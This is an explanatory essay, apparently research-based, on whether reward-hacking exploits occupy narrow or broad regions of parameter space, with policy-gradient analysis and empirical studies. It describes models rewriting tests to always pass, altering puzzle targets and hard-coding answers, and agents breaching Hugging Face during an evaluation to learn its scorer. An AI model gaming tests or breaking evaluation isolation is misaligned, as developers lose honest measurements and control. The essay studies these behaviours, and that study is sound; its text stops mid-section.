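# Whether high-reward exploits occupy narrow or broad regions of a network's parameter space

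## What a reward exploit is, and four senses in which it can be narrow or broad

Reward hacking happens when a machine-learning system learns to score well on its training measure without doing what its designers wanted. Developers can seldom directly measure what they want, such as helpful answers or working software, so they train on something they can compute: the output of a reward model (a second network fitted to human preferences), the results of a test suite, or a score from another language model acting as judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) calls these proxy rewards, and calls what they approximate the true reward. An exploit is a behavior that earns a high proxy reward and a low true reward.

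*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) turns this into a criterion for individual attempts. Each attempt a at task x has a proxy reward P(x, a) and a true reward T(x, a), both between 0 and 1. The attempt counts as a hack when P(x, a) ≥ α and T(x, a) ≤ β, for cut-offs α and β. For programming tasks, P is the score on the tests used in training, and T is the score on separate tests not used in training.

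Quite different behaviours meet this definition. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, distinguishes between exploiting learned reward models, exploiting visible test cases, tampering with the environment in which the code runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear because approval earns reward, falls under the first. When the flaw is in how the task was written, researchers often call the exploit specification gaming.

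Researchers disagree about how easily training produces such exploits. Some infer from their frequency that many training paths lead to them. Others think the most extreme ones occupy regions so small that training almost never enters them.

### A coding model that can edit its own test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment in which both the proxy reward and the true reward are easy to compute. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. The puzzle comes as two files, one with a blank for the expression and one with a test that checks it, and the model can edit both. It can therefore pass the test by solving the puzzle, by replacing the target with a number it can reach, or by rewriting the test to always report success. The proxy reward is 1 whenever the test passes. The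 true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle, and training never uses it.

A language model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Parameter space has one dimension for each weight, so a complete setting of the weights is a single point, and training moves that point. In reinforcement learning, the model starts with an initial policy, produces sample attempts (rollouts), and receives a proxy reward for each. A gradient step then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that makes the better-scoring rollouts more likely. The order of the tasks and the sampling of the rollouts are random, and a number called the seed fixes these choices. Runs that differ only in their seeds are repeats of the same experiment.

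When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models in this way, two learned to hack and the other six got better at the puzzle. They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which cheated, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked before, hacked in over 96% of its attempts at the final evaluation, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning. The loophole and the reward were the same throughout. The Qwen model's architecture was also unchanged, but reinforcement learning started from a different point. A claim about how easy an exploit is to find therefore needs to specify the starting point.

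### Edge instantiation, and a reply

A more general worry concerns the maximum of the score, regardless of where training starts. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* states the hypothesis that, for most goals people might try to formalise, the highest-scoring solution lies at a "weird extreme" of the solution space. Its best-known example is a proposal to train machines to make humans smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the solution with the most smiles would be a universe tiled with microscopic smiley faces. Stuart Russell explains that maximising some features of a solution tends to push every unconstrained feature to an extreme. If only the number of faces counts, each face becomes as small as possible. On this account, odd solutions arise systematically, whereas vague wording would produce a random mixture of odd and ordinary ones.

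Simple patches tend to replace one extreme behavior with another. In a thought experiment from Arbital, an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace. If it is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other agents to carry the water. If it gets full reward for any cauldron holding at least four buckets of water, it can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by refilling the cauldron over and over.

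*Catastrophic Goodhart* makes a related statistical argument. Developers often penalise a model for drifting from the model it started as. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward under this penalty while achieving no more true reward than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policies achieve arbitrarily high true reward. These results establish which policies exist, but not whether a training run would find them.

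A gradient step uses only the rollouts that occurred, so a reward that no rollout collected has no effect on the weights. Suppose a game contains a glitch worth a million points that only a fixed sequence of 300 moves triggers. A player choosing at random among ten moves each time would hit the sequence with probability 10⁻³⁰⁰. The glitch may give the maximum proxy reward and still have no influence on what the model learns. *Reward is not the optimization target* similarly describes reward as something that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" during training. The essay's thesis, however, is that trained agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. A model can rewrite its test without valuing reward in that way, so ordinary reward hacking does not refute the essay.

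However, the reply covers only the search over weights that training carries out. Arbital mostly discusses advanced agents that themselves search over plans, and its argument requires only one stage of such an agent to optimise strongly. A trained model that searches widely while it runs could find an extreme that no training rollout contained. The reply is strongest for exploits that the weights must acquire during training, which are the ones the distinction between narrow and broad regions applies to.

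### Four quantities that "narrow" can mean

Somebody who calls an exploit narrow may have any of four quantities in mind.

*Local volume* measures how many nearby networks behave alike. If we start at a network that shows the exploit and move in a straight line until the behaviour differs by more than a set amount, and do this in every direction, we mark out a region. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) defines local volume as the measure of that region, for example its probability under the distribution from which a network's initial weights are drawn. The choice of measure matters because some of these regions have infinite volume in the ordinary geometric sense. The probabilities are all minute (about one in 10 to the power of 360 million for Pythia 31M, a small language model), so "small" has to mean smaller than the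 volume of some other behaviour.

*Sharpness* measures how much reward a small change to the weights can remove. Let J(w) be the average proxy reward at weights w. Ackermann and colleagues call a maximum w flat, for a radius r and a tolerance L, if J(w) − J(w + e) ≤ L for every change e no longer than r. A maximum fails this condition if reward falls by more than L in even one direction within that radius, whereas volume depends on all directions together. An ellipse with half-axes of 0.01 and 100 has the same area as a circle of radius 1, yet a step of just over 0.01 from its center can leave it. An exploit can therefore be sharp and still occupy a large volume.

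Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often corresponds to sharp maxima. Their proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that varies smoothly, and they acknowledge that it does not cover regions that are flat but wrong. In one of their training runs, a small model learned to fool a language-model judge on school mathematics, and the true reward collapsed just as the gradient grew large. They link the gradient's size to sharpness. If they are right about that link, training reached the exploit even though it was sharp.

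The *basin of attraction* of an exploit is the set of starting points from which training ends in that exploit. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish their neighbourhoods from basins in this sense, because a basin includes distant networks that behave nothing like the final one. The concept comes from the study of dynamical systems. *The tentacles landscape* (Groisman, 2026) describes the outcome a system reaches as determined by the basins rather than by the end states themselves. When training is random, a basin has no sharp boundary, and each starting point has some probability of ending in the exploit.

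*Sampling probability* is the chance that one rollout of the starting policy shows the exploit. It describes the outputs of one network, not a region of parameter space. Training can still find an exploit when this probability is low. The fine-tuned models of Khalifa and colleagues began reinforcement learning with hacking rates near zero, and several were using the exploit within 100 steps. An exploit with a one-in-a-thousand chance per rollout would appear about 20 times in 20,000 rollouts, even if the model learned nothing during the run. But no feasible number of rollouts would produce the 300-move glitch by chance.

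### A hole in a level green and a hole in a funnel

Biophysicists encountered the difference between a small target and a small basin when studying how proteins fold. A chain of 100 amino acids, with at least two possible shapes for each, has at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible shapes. Trying one every picosecond would take about ten billion years, but real proteins fold in minutes or hours at most. *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times* (Ivankov and Finkelstein, 2020) compares blind search to a ball rolling on a level golf green until it happens to drop into the hole.

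Now keep the hole exactly as it is and tilt the ground, so that the whole green slopes down towards it. The hole has the same area and the same steep sides as before. In terms of a network, the exploit's local volume and sharpness have not changed. Its basin, which on the level green was little more than the hole itself, has become the whole green, and nearly every ball ends up in it. (Ivankov and Finkelstein argue that a funnel alone does not explain protein folding, which also depends on how the folded part of the chain separates from the unfolded part. The geometry is all that the comparison needs.)

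Reward slopes towards an exploit when partial versions of the exploit get partial credit. A coding model that copies the expected answer of one visible test into its program gets a little reward, and it gets a little more for copying a second answer. The 300-move glitch gives no reward until the last move, so the reward around it is flat.

In many dimensions, almost all of a basin's volume can lie far from the state the system settles into. Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, simulated a ring of 83 oscillators, each coupled to its two neighbours, which settles into one of many stable patterns. They pushed the system away from a pattern in 1,000 random directions and recorded how far it could go before it left the basin. Boxes built from these distances, added up over all the patterns, filled at most 10⁻³⁴ of the space of possible states. Yet random starting states do settle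 into the patterns, so almost all of the basins' volume must lie outside the boxes, in long, thin tentacles that measurements near the pattern miss. Groisman later proved that basins have this shape in a related ring. With 200 oscillators, his formula gives the fully synchronised pattern a basin of about a tenth of the space, although the largest ball that fits around the pattern inside its basin does not grow with the number of oscillators.

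Neural networks may not work the same way. Zhang and Strogatz expect tentacles where the number of end states grows more slowly than exponentially with the size of the system, because a modest number of compact basins could not fill a high-dimensional space. Networks have exponentially many low-loss minima, as Groisman notes, so the argument does not carry over directly. *Rare but stable* (2026) also describes a system of moving oscillators in which the basins of the tested states have no tentacles. Beyond a certain distance from one of these states, the system no longer returns to it. A small neighbourhood around an exploiting network could therefore belong to a vast basin or a tiny one.

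### Agreement between seeds

If ten runs with different seeds all end in the same exploit, that is good evidence that their starting policy lies well inside the exploit's basin under that reward and training method. Other starting points may not, as the fine-tuning in *Countdown-Code* showed. When every run starts from the same trained weights, the seeds vary only the tasks and rollouts, so even perfect agreement does not show how much of parameter space the basin covers.

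Agreement between runs doesn't indicate local volume or sharpness. Ten runs can reach the same exploit even if its region is small, just as ten balls can roll down a funnel into a narrow hole. Disagreement doesn't indicate them either, because an exploit could be flat and have a large volume but lie beyond a level stretch that no run crosses. Sampling probability is indirectly related to agreement, since an exploit that is common in the starting policy's rollouts gives every seed something to reinforce, which is one way for runs to agree. Measuring sampling probability requires rollouts from the starting policy, not more training runs.

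### The two positions

The strongest argument that exploits are broad is about how easily training can reach them. Imperfect rewards are common, and training reinforces whatever the proxy rewards. A model needs to find only one of the many ways to cheat, so the set of exploits can be easy to reach even if each one is narrow. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that across a wide range of environments and reward pairs, optimising the proxy is highly likely to improve the true reward at first and then to harm it. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a sibling model trained further with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey calls the comparison suggestive, which seems right for a single model family. All of this could hold even if an exploiting network had a small local volume.

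Defenders of the narrow view can accept all of that and still doubt that training finds the most extreme exploits. The exploit with the highest proxy reward may require a long, exact sequence of actions that the starting policy has almost no chance of producing, with no partial credit along the way. As training concentrates on strategies that already get high reward, the model samples fewer unusual ones, so the chance of finding the sequence can fall further. If the maximum is also very sharp, an ordinary gradient step may jump over it. But a tiny region can still be reachable if a funnel leads into it, so defenders must also show either that the basin is small or that the policy has a negligible chance of sampling the exploit and no slope leads towards it.

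Both positions can be true, since overwriting a test and finding a 300-move glitch are different exploits. They conflict over the cases in between, and over whether learning a modest exploit moves the weights to a point from which a more extreme one is easy to reach.

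## How reinforcement learning comes upon an exploit

Reinforcement learning works on what a model already does, so an exploit has to appear in some rollouts before training can reward it. Its reward then has to outweigh whatever else training is reinforcing. Simple formulas describe both conditions, but real training runs depart from them in important ways.

### One training step

At each step of policy-gradient training, a coding model might write eight answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of 256 answers, or rollouts. The gradient update then makes answers with above-average proxy rewards more likely and the others less likely.

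*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method, REINFORCE, as gradient ascent on the average reward J. Each step adds α∇J to the weights, where α is a small learning rate and ∇J is the average, over rollouts y, of r(y) ∇log π(y). The reward is r(y), the probability that the model gives to y is π(y), and ∇log π(y) is the direction in parameter space in which that probability rises fastest. Each rollout therefore moves the weights towards producing it again, in proportion to its reward. Subtracting the average reward from each r(y) makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected value.

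GRPO, the variant that Khalifa and colleagues used for Countdown-Code, compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) approximate the weight each attempt gets as (q − μ)/σ, where q is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Suppose one of eight attempts passes the test and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 1/8 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the successful attempt gets a weight of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every weight is zero and the problem contributes nothing. The calculation uses only the proxy reward, so an attempt that passes by rewriting the test gets the same weight as one that passes by solving the puzzle.

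### Why a rare exploit grows slowly at first

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each option and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The simplest policy of this kind has one adjustable logit θ(a) for each complete response a:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b)), where the sum runs over all responses b.

Raising θ(a) slightly raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Adding up these effects on the average reward J gives

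∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a) (r(a) − J).

A response's logit moves at a speed equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward beats the average.

If an exploit has a small probability p and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0, its logit rises by about αp per step. Its probability grows by a fraction of about αp to 2αp, depending on how the other responses share the remaining probability. This growth rate is at first proportional to p, so an exploit at p = 10⁻⁴ takes a hundred times as long to double as one at 10⁻². The time an exploit needs to become common is proportional to 1/p, and about nine-tenths of that time goes into the first tenfold rise. A graph of the hacking rate would look flat for most of the run and then rise sharply.

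Real networks don't have a separate logit for each response, because all responses share the same weights. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves a version of the rule that covers them. If responses are grouped by outcome, such as success, error or a fallback answer, the gradient of an outcome's probability is that probability multiplied by the average of ∇log π(y) over the responses with that outcome. Under a standard assumption about the network, this average has bounded length, so the gradient approaches zero as the outcome becomes rare. The proof concerns expected gradients. In an actual run, the model samples the exploit only occasionally, so most steps don't reinforce it. But when the exploit is the only success among eight attempts, it gets a weight of 2.6 regardless of how rare it was.

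The other factor in the rule, r(a) − J, depends on how well the model can do the task honestly. If honest solutions also earn 1 and the model finds them 90% of the time, an exploit that always passes beats the average by only 0.1. If the model solves 10% of the problems, the exploit beats the average by 0.9 and grows about nine times as fast from the same p. Consistent with this, Deng and colleagues found that hacking took over earlier when they ordered problems from easy to hard than under many other orderings. They suggest that correct answers were too rare on the hard problems to compete with the hacks.

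### Vanishing gradients and coverage collapse

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a related bound on the expected gradient for a whole prompt. The gradient's length is at most a constant times STD^(2/3), where STD is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own responses. The constant depends on the length of the responses and on how sensitive the logits are to the weights. If nearly all responses earn the same reward, the model learns almost nothing from that prompt, even if that reward is low. For the exploit above, STD is √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.001 when p is one in a million. The same problem affects PPO, another widely used policy-gradient method.

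Taking more samples does not always solve this. Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few labels that they could calculate the exact gradient instead of estimating it from samples. They first trained small networks to spread their guesses over several labels for each example. Then they rewarded a single label, which for some examples was not among the ones the network had learned to guess. Even with the exact gradient, reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly to reproduce given answers, reached a high reward quickly.

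"Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models" proves that, in a simplified linear model, the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/STD², where STD is the standard deviation of the reward under the initial model. The time for supervised fine-tuning grows only as ln(1/STD). If the exploit has probability p = 10⁻⁶ and earns a reward of 1 while all other outputs earn 0, these quantities are about 1,000,000 and 7, ignoring constants. Reinforcement learning is slower because it raises p, whose slope with respect to the exploit's logit is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is tiny. Fine-tuning on the exploit raises log p, whose slope is 1 − p, which is largest when p is tiny.

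On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, Razin and colleagues tried higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output. None of these raised the training reward above the 0.10 that ordinary reinforcement learning achieved. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand raised it to 0.54, and most of the gain remained when they used 40% of the fine-tuning steps and 1% of the labelled examples. They wanted to help models learn the intended task, but the same mathematics applies to an exploit. A few cheating examples in the fine-tuning data can lead a model to an exploit that reinforcement learning alone would take impractically long to reach.

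A high-scoring response can also become rarer while training appears to be going well. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the average number of attempts a model needs to produce a best-scoring response. They construct a task in which this number starts at six or fewer. REINFORCE then drives the probability of the best response down to an exponentially small value, even though the average reward rises at every step. Training stalls and needs exponentially many steps to recover. The collapse occurs with exact gradients, with or without a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

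Under the softmax rule, training can raise a common answer's logit faster than that of a rare exploit with a higher reward. Suppose a decent answer has probability 0.5 and reward 0.8, an exploit has probability 0.01 and reward 1, and everything else has reward 0. The average reward is 0.41. The decent answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.39 = 0.195, and the exploit's rises at 0.01 × 0.59 = 0.0059, which is about 33 times slower. As the decent answer becomes more probable, less probability is left for everything else, including the exploit.

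This gives some support to the view that training misses the most extreme exploits. But the theorem shows that collapse can happen on a constructed task, not that it usually does. Collapse also depends on the algorithm. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of models, coverage survives if the drift penalty is strong and its reference point is regularly updated to the latest version of the model. Training this way would keep high-scoring exploits within reach for the same reason it keeps high-scoring solutions there.

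### The chance that a run ever samples the exploit

If every rollout independently shows the exploit with probability p, the chance that N rollouts all miss it is (1 − p)^N. Because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, this is almost exactly exp(−pN). The chance that the run samples the exploit at least once is therefore

1 − exp(−pN).

A run of 1,000 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight attempts at each, has N = 256,000 rollouts.

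| Sampling probability p | Expected appearances in 256,000 rollouts | Runs that sample it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 25.6 | almost all |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.56 | 92% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.256 | 23% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0256 | 2.5% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00256 | 0.26% |

Practically every seed samples the exploit when p is 10⁻⁴, but only about one in 390 does when p is 10⁻⁸. Different seeds will therefore tend to give the same result at both ends of the table and differ only in the middle. The middle is fairly small, since between 5% and 95% of runs sample the exploit when p is between about 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, less than a factor of 60. Sampling probabilities can differ by many more orders of magnitude than that, so seeds should often give the same result even if the first discovery is a matter of chance.

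The formula depends on p and N only through their product. Training for a hundred times as many rollouts raises the chance of encountering an exploit with p = 10⁻⁸ from 0.26% to 23%. An exploit that never appears in a set of small experiments may well appear in a much larger run with the same starting policy and loophole. Deng and colleagues found small-scale evidence of the effect of N. Increasing attempts per problem from 16 to 32 or 64 could make hacking take over at an earlier step.

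### Where the formula fails

The main problem is that p changes during training. If p(t) is the sampling probability at rollout t, the sum of p(t) over all rollouts should replace pN. Suppose the model gets better at honest solutions and p halves every 100 steps. With 256 rollouts per step, even an endless run would then produce the exploit only as often, on average, as about 37,000 rollouts at the starting probability. An exploit that starts at 10⁻⁵ would turn up in 31% of such runs, rather than the 92% in the table. If training instead makes the model more likely to edit test files for legitimate reasons, p may rise before the model first cheats.

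Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs of two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on programming problems from LeetCode. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a function that would test the solution but did not show the function's code, so the model could write its own, weaker version. They recorded the onset of hacking, the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hacked. Some policies that hacked more often before training took substantially longer to reach the onset than policies that had hacked less. The onset for the same starting policy also varied greatly when the researchers changed the learning rate or the order of the problems, and it differed between repeated runs of one recipe. Using a simulator, they found problem orderings that delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four baseline orderings.

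The starting probability is still relevant despite these results. Deng and colleagues acknowledge earlier work that found it informative about the onset of hacking. Their policies also hacked often enough that training was almost certain to sample a hack, so the runs are better evidence about how hacking grows after its first discovery than about how it is discovered.

A model may sample an exploit once without learning it. An exploit that started with a probability of 10⁻⁶ may still be so rare after being reinforced once that it doesn't appear again before the run ends. But a single success can have a larger effect than the softmax rule suggests, because a network's weights affect its behaviour on every problem. Deng and colleagues' simulator accounts for this by estimating how much rewarding a hack on one problem increases hacking on the others. The estimated effect was strongest for a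 problem that asks for the number of ways to colour a grid. In the example they show, the model returned memorised answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else.

In another set of their runs, the loophole was that a solution could get full reward by passing only the examples printed in the prompt. Among the solutions that did so, ordinary faulty programs were fairly common and hard-coded answers were much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually dominated. If each response had its own logit, the share of faulty programs would have grown faster, since they were more common and earned the same reward. Hard-coding may have overtaken them because the same trick works on every problem, whereas a faulty program passes the examples only when its fault happens not to affect them.

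Finally, the formula assumes that only the complete exploit earns reward. If an exploit has three independent parts, each of which the model produces in one rollout out of a thousand, the full exploit has a probability of 10⁻⁹, and only 0.026% of runs would sample it. But if the first part alone earns some reward, it will appear about 256 times in the run, and training can make it common. The second part then appears together with the first about once in a thousand rollouts, and the third can be added in the same way, so the model never has to produce all three rare parts at once by chance.

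*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves that the difference is as large as this example suggests for a linear model that must produce one particular sequence of N tokens. When the reward checks only the finished sequence, the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the starting model's chance of producing the sequence. This number can be exponential in N for sequences on which the model does little better than guessing. If the reward checks the sequence after every token, the number grows only linearly with N. The paper's reward was for correct answers, but the proof doesn't require the designers to have wanted the sequence.

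### Two routes to hacking in Countdown-Code

Countdown-Code, the environment in which a model can edit both a puzzle and its test, provides complete training histories to compare with these ideas. Khalifa and colleagues trained on 4,000 puzzles for five passes, with eight attempts per puzzle in each pass, for a total of 160,000 rollouts. By the sampling formula, an exploit with a starting probability of 10⁻⁵ per rollout should appear at least once in about 80% of runs of this length, and one starting at 10⁻⁶ in about 15%.

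Only two models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack under reinforcement learning alone. After training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked in about 60% of its attempts, always by changing the puzzle. In one example it had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. After several failed sums it calculated 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175, wrote down that expression, and changed the target to 175. This exploit differs little from an honest failure, because the model had already written an expression that missed the target and only had to change one more number in the file it was editing. That may be why reinforcement learning could find it without help.

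For models that had not hacked, Khalifa and colleagues added the fine-tuning stage described earlier. Its examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They kept every solution that passed the test. This common practice removes honest failures but keeps successful cheating, so hacks made up 1.2% of the examples. A model that reproduced its training data faithfully would cheat in about 1% of its attempts. Each reinforcement learning step, with 256 rollouts, would then include two or three hacks from the beginning, so finding the first one would no longer depend on luck.

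Like Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B went on to hack in most of its attempts. A control run shows that the cheating examples caused the hacking, not fine-tuning in general. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the data and repeated the same reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout and the true reward rose to about 0.78.

They also varied the share of cheating examples while keeping the total at 2,000. With 5%, the models began to hack later than with 10% or 20%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the hacking rate eventually reached about 80% with all three shares, so the share affected only the timing. In Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the 5% runs levelled off at about 19% and 40%, while the others reached 45% to 52%. The share seems to matter more than the number of cheating examples. Llama-3.2-3B hacked in fewer than 20% of its attempts after fine-tuning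 on the large dataset, which contained about 187 hacks, but in about 80% after fine-tuning on the small one, which contained 100. We would expect this if fine-tuning works by setting the starting probability.

The starting probability can't explain everything. Qwen2.5-3B reached a hacking rate of 60% without fine-tuning, but only 19% after fine-tuning on data with 5% hacks. The other 95% of the examples showed it how to solve the puzzles, which may have raised its average reward and reduced the exploit's advantage. Llama-3.1-8B, which resisted hacking after the same fine-tuning as the Qwen models, is harder to explain. Khalifa and colleagues suggest differences in its earlier training as the cause. Fine-tuning may have left its sampling probability far below 1%, or the model may have sampled hacks that did not then become more common. Sampling many rollouts just before reinforcement learning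 would show which happened.

The two routes also led to different exploits. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which learned to hack only after fine-tuning, almost always rewrote the test to report success, as o4-mini had done in some of its solutions. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct never modified the test file. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples taught a particular way of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat. The models also differ in size, which complicates the comparison, but the result fits the sampling account. Both exploits were available to both models and earned the same reward, and each model settled on the one it was probably more likely to produce at the start.

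Hacking also replaced honest work in some models. The true reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B fell as hacking spread, although solving a puzzle earned as much reward as rewriting the test. The softmax rule can explain this if we treat solving the puzzle and rewriting the test as two strategies. If honest attempts succeed 70% of the time and the rewritten test always passes, the exploit has an average advantage of 0.3, and training keeps making it more likely until the honest strategy has almost disappeared.

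### Exploits that a model can work out

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that real agents aren't covered by the textbook theorems guaranteeing that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest reward, because training reinforces only what an agent has done. One of those algorithms, value iteration, estimates the value of every situation and passes high values back to the situations that lead there, so a large reward anywhere eventually affects behavior everywhere. In Turner's example, an agent trained this way would have to travel to the other side of the world to take a very rewarding drug. But a real agent that tried every possible action at least once would soon destroy itself, so real agents leave most things untried. Turner limits the argument to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the agent learns directly from its own attempts.

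His argument is about rewards that the agent never collects, and he accepts that training will reinforce an exploit once the agent has stumbled on it. If an agent might press its own reward button by accident early in training, he advises keeping the button away from it until it can foresee the consequences.

Critics reply that a capable model can find an exploit by working out what would score well, rather than stumbling on it. The prompt in Countdown-Code includes the whole test and the rule that only a passing test earns a reward. A model that has learned what tests are can infer that changing the test would earn the reward. A policy that picks whatever it predicts will score well will also tend to outscore one that simply tries to do the task, so gradient descent will tend to favor it.

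This reply changes our estimate of p more than it changes the formula. A model that chose tokens at random would almost never produce the dozens of exact tokens needed to rewrite a test, but a model that has thought of rewriting the test can easily type them. The probability of sampling the exploit is therefore roughly the probability that the model thinks of it times the probability that the model then acts on the idea, and the exploit's length hardly matters. Turner's argument still applies to exploits that a model neither samples nor has any way to infer, but there are fewer of these for a model that reasons well.

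*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) shows models discovering an exploit within a single attempt. Each model played ten consecutive games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with a memory of its earlier games and a planted loophole that exposed the solution. Three of the five models tested, including GPT-5-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used the loophole. They often won and lost several games before finding it, and almost always used it again afterward. The models therefore still had to explore, but they did so in context, without changes to their weights.

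Longer tasks of this kind give a model more chances to find an exploit in each rollout. If it has a 5% chance of noticing the loophole in any one game, it has about a 40% chance of noticing it at least once in ten games. If the games were part of training, the reward would then reinforce everything that led up to the discovery, including any reasoning about how to score well. But the other two models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, never used the loophole in this setting, so the ability to reason doesn't guarantee that a model will find an exploit or choose to use it. Some exploits also can't be inferred from what the model sees. A model could infer the 300-move glitch from the game's source code, but from the screen alone it would have no reason to try the first move.

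## How often separate training runs end in the same exploit

If a capable model can work out where a loophole is, other models should find it too. Reports of repeated hacking are common, but researchers measure repetition in different ways. They may sample many rollouts from one trained model, train one starting policy several times with different seeds, train several base models in one environment, or compare finished models from different developers.

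A thousand rollouts of one trained model all come from a single point in parameter space. Training reached that point once, so the rollouts count as one run when studying the basin of attraction.

If we train the same starting policy several times with different random seeds, the fraction of runs that end in the exploit is an estimate of how likely that policy is to end there under that reward and training method.

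Training several base models adds starting points, but not always in the same parameter space. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, for example, have different numbers of weights in different arrangements, so their parameter spaces are separate and no single basin could contain both. If both learn an exploit, the environment makes it easy to reach from at least two sets of released weights.

Finished models from different developers differ in architecture, data and rewards at the same time, and the developers seldom publish the details. If these models learn the same exploit, that suggests a common cause but doesn't show what it is.

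A paper may use "seed" to mean either a repeated attempt by a finished network or a separate training run. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) evaluate four finished large models over 100 episodes from five seeds, and they also train a smaller model three separate times, with a different seed each time. Only the three training runs bear on how reliably training reaches an exploit.

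### What a handful of runs can establish

Suppose each training run independently ends in the exploit with the same unknown probability q. Then the probability that all n runs end in it is qⁿ. If q were 0.37, three out of three runs would still end in the exploit about 5% of the time, so a result of 3 out of 3 only rules out values of q below 0.37 at the usual 95% level. In general, if all n runs end in the exploit, the lower bound on q is 0.05^(1/n), and if none do, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

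| Runs that ended in the exploit | One-sided 95% bound on q |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | above 37% |
| 5 of 5 | above 55% |
| 7 of 10 | above 39% |
| 10 of 10 | above 74% |
| 0 of 3 | below 63% |
| 0 of 10 | below 26% |

Showing that q exceeds 95% would take 59 hacking runs in a row. Deng and colleagues put one run of Qwen3-4B at about 49 hours on A100 processors, so 59 runs would take about 2,900 hours. Few researchers will use that much computing time, and most papers on reward hacking use between three and ten seeds.

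Sampling more rollouts per run doesn't tighten these bounds. Testing three trained models on 1,000 problems each still gives a sample of three, because all of a model's rollouts depend on the outcome of the same training run.

### Many rollouts of one model

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of its attempts at HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. o3 cheated every time on one RE-Bench task, which asked it to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR noted that models could see the scoring code in the RE-Bench tasks, which may explain much of the difference.

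When METR tested o3, the model cheated in a large share of its sampled attempts at some tasks. These results don't show whether a second training run of o3 would have produced the same habit. The cheating rate also differed between the two task sets, so no single number describes the model's tendency to cheat.

Rollouts can also depend on one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. The agents were supposed to be isolated but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If a few agents had the idea and the rest picked it up from the messages, 700 attackers would be weak evidence that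 each agent would have attacked alone.

### Repeated training from one starting policy

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about detecting reward hacking, provides the clearest record of individual seeds. They trained Qwen3.5-4B ten times on short programming problems. The prompt showed one test per problem and hid the rest. A program earned a reward of 1 for passing the visible test, minus a small penalty for length, so printing the one expected answer was enough to earn the reward and was usually shorter than a real solution.

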